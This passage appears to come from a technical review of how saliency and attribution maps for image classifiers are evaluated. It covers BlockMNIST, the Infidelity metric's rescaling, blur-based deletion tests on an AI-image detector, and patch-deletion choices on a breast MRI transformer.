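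The objection to retraining doesn't apply to BlockMNIST, because Shah and colleagues explained the same network they tested and knew where the relevant pixels were. The defence based on sensitivity is still available. If digit-like strokes appeared in the null block, the score might well change, and a gradient there correctly indicates this for small changes. Shah and colleagues agree that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but they object that people use these maps to find the regions *of this picture* that mattered, and that someone who sees a bright null block will conclude that the network relied on the square patch. On the evidence they give, the objection seems right to me for that use.

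Leakage is a less certain explanation for the negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. Objects in photographs change position, so leakage could occur. But a photograph has no block known to be irrelevant, and leakage alone would spread brightness over places where objects sometimes appear, which wouldn't necessarily make the brightest pixels less useful than the dimmest.

### How far the tests can be trusted

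Soft pullbacks scored better than raw gradients on Infidelity, a metric that needs neither retraining nor known relevant pixels. It is the average squared error of a map's predictions of how the network's output changes when the picture changes, after rescaling the map to fit as well as possible, so lower scores are better. The soft pullbacks' advantage came from large changes to the picture. With tiny changes, Infidelity would test sensitivity, which the raw gradient measures exactly.

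A map that uses no information from the network can also score surprisingly well. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a network that detects AI-generated product photographs. On 184 pictures, Integrated Gradients had an Infidelity of 3.31, where lower is better, a transformer version of Grad-CAM had 2.14, and its relative Grad-CAM++ had 1.22. Constant control maps, which don't depend on the detector, scored about 1.1 to 1.2. None of the three methods is a raw gradient, so the result doesn't show how raw gradients would have scored.

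The rescaling may be partly responsible. Suppose four random blurs lower a score by 2, 3, 2 and 3. A flat map predicts the same drop for every blur, which is 2.5 with the best scaling, and its mean squared error is 0.25. Suppose another map has positive and negative values that add up to −1, 1, −1 and 1 over the four blurred areas. Its sums are higher for the blurs that do more damage, but no single scaling factor can bring all four close to the actual drops, so its lowest possible error is 6.25. A map can therefore do better on infidelity just by predicting that every blur lowers the score. Integrated Gradients has values of both signs, so this could have hurt its results here, though that is a guess.

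In a different test, Kuturin and colleagues blurred regions of each picture in the order that a map ranked them and measured the average drop in the detector's logit. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both produced larger drops than a random order did, on locally edited photographs and on fully generated ones. The outcome depended on the detector. With an earlier version, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map did measurably better than random on those photographs. With that earlier detector, one family of methods appeared to be at a disadvantage when regions were blurred and at an advantage when they were replaced with their average colour, although neither difference was statistically clear.

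Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared ways of deleting parts of a breast MRI scan. They deleted patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence, so a lower figure means a better ranking:

| Order of deletion | Black patches | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
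| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods are almost indistinguishable from a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch, both methods are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches look so unlike a real scan that they disrupt the network no matter which patches are covered first.

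Grad-CAM's figure also rose from 0.336 to 0.475 when they averaged its maps over all the classes. Part of its advantage therefore came from being given the class to explain, and comparing it with methods that ignore the class would be unfair. The study covers a single transformer with 57 per cent accuracy and includes no raw gradients, so it is evidence more about the tests than about the methods.

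Attention masking avoids the need to replace deleted pixels, but it works only in transformers. A ResNet50 has no attention to mask, so testing its raw gradient by deletion still requires choosing replacement values and deciding whether to retrain the network.
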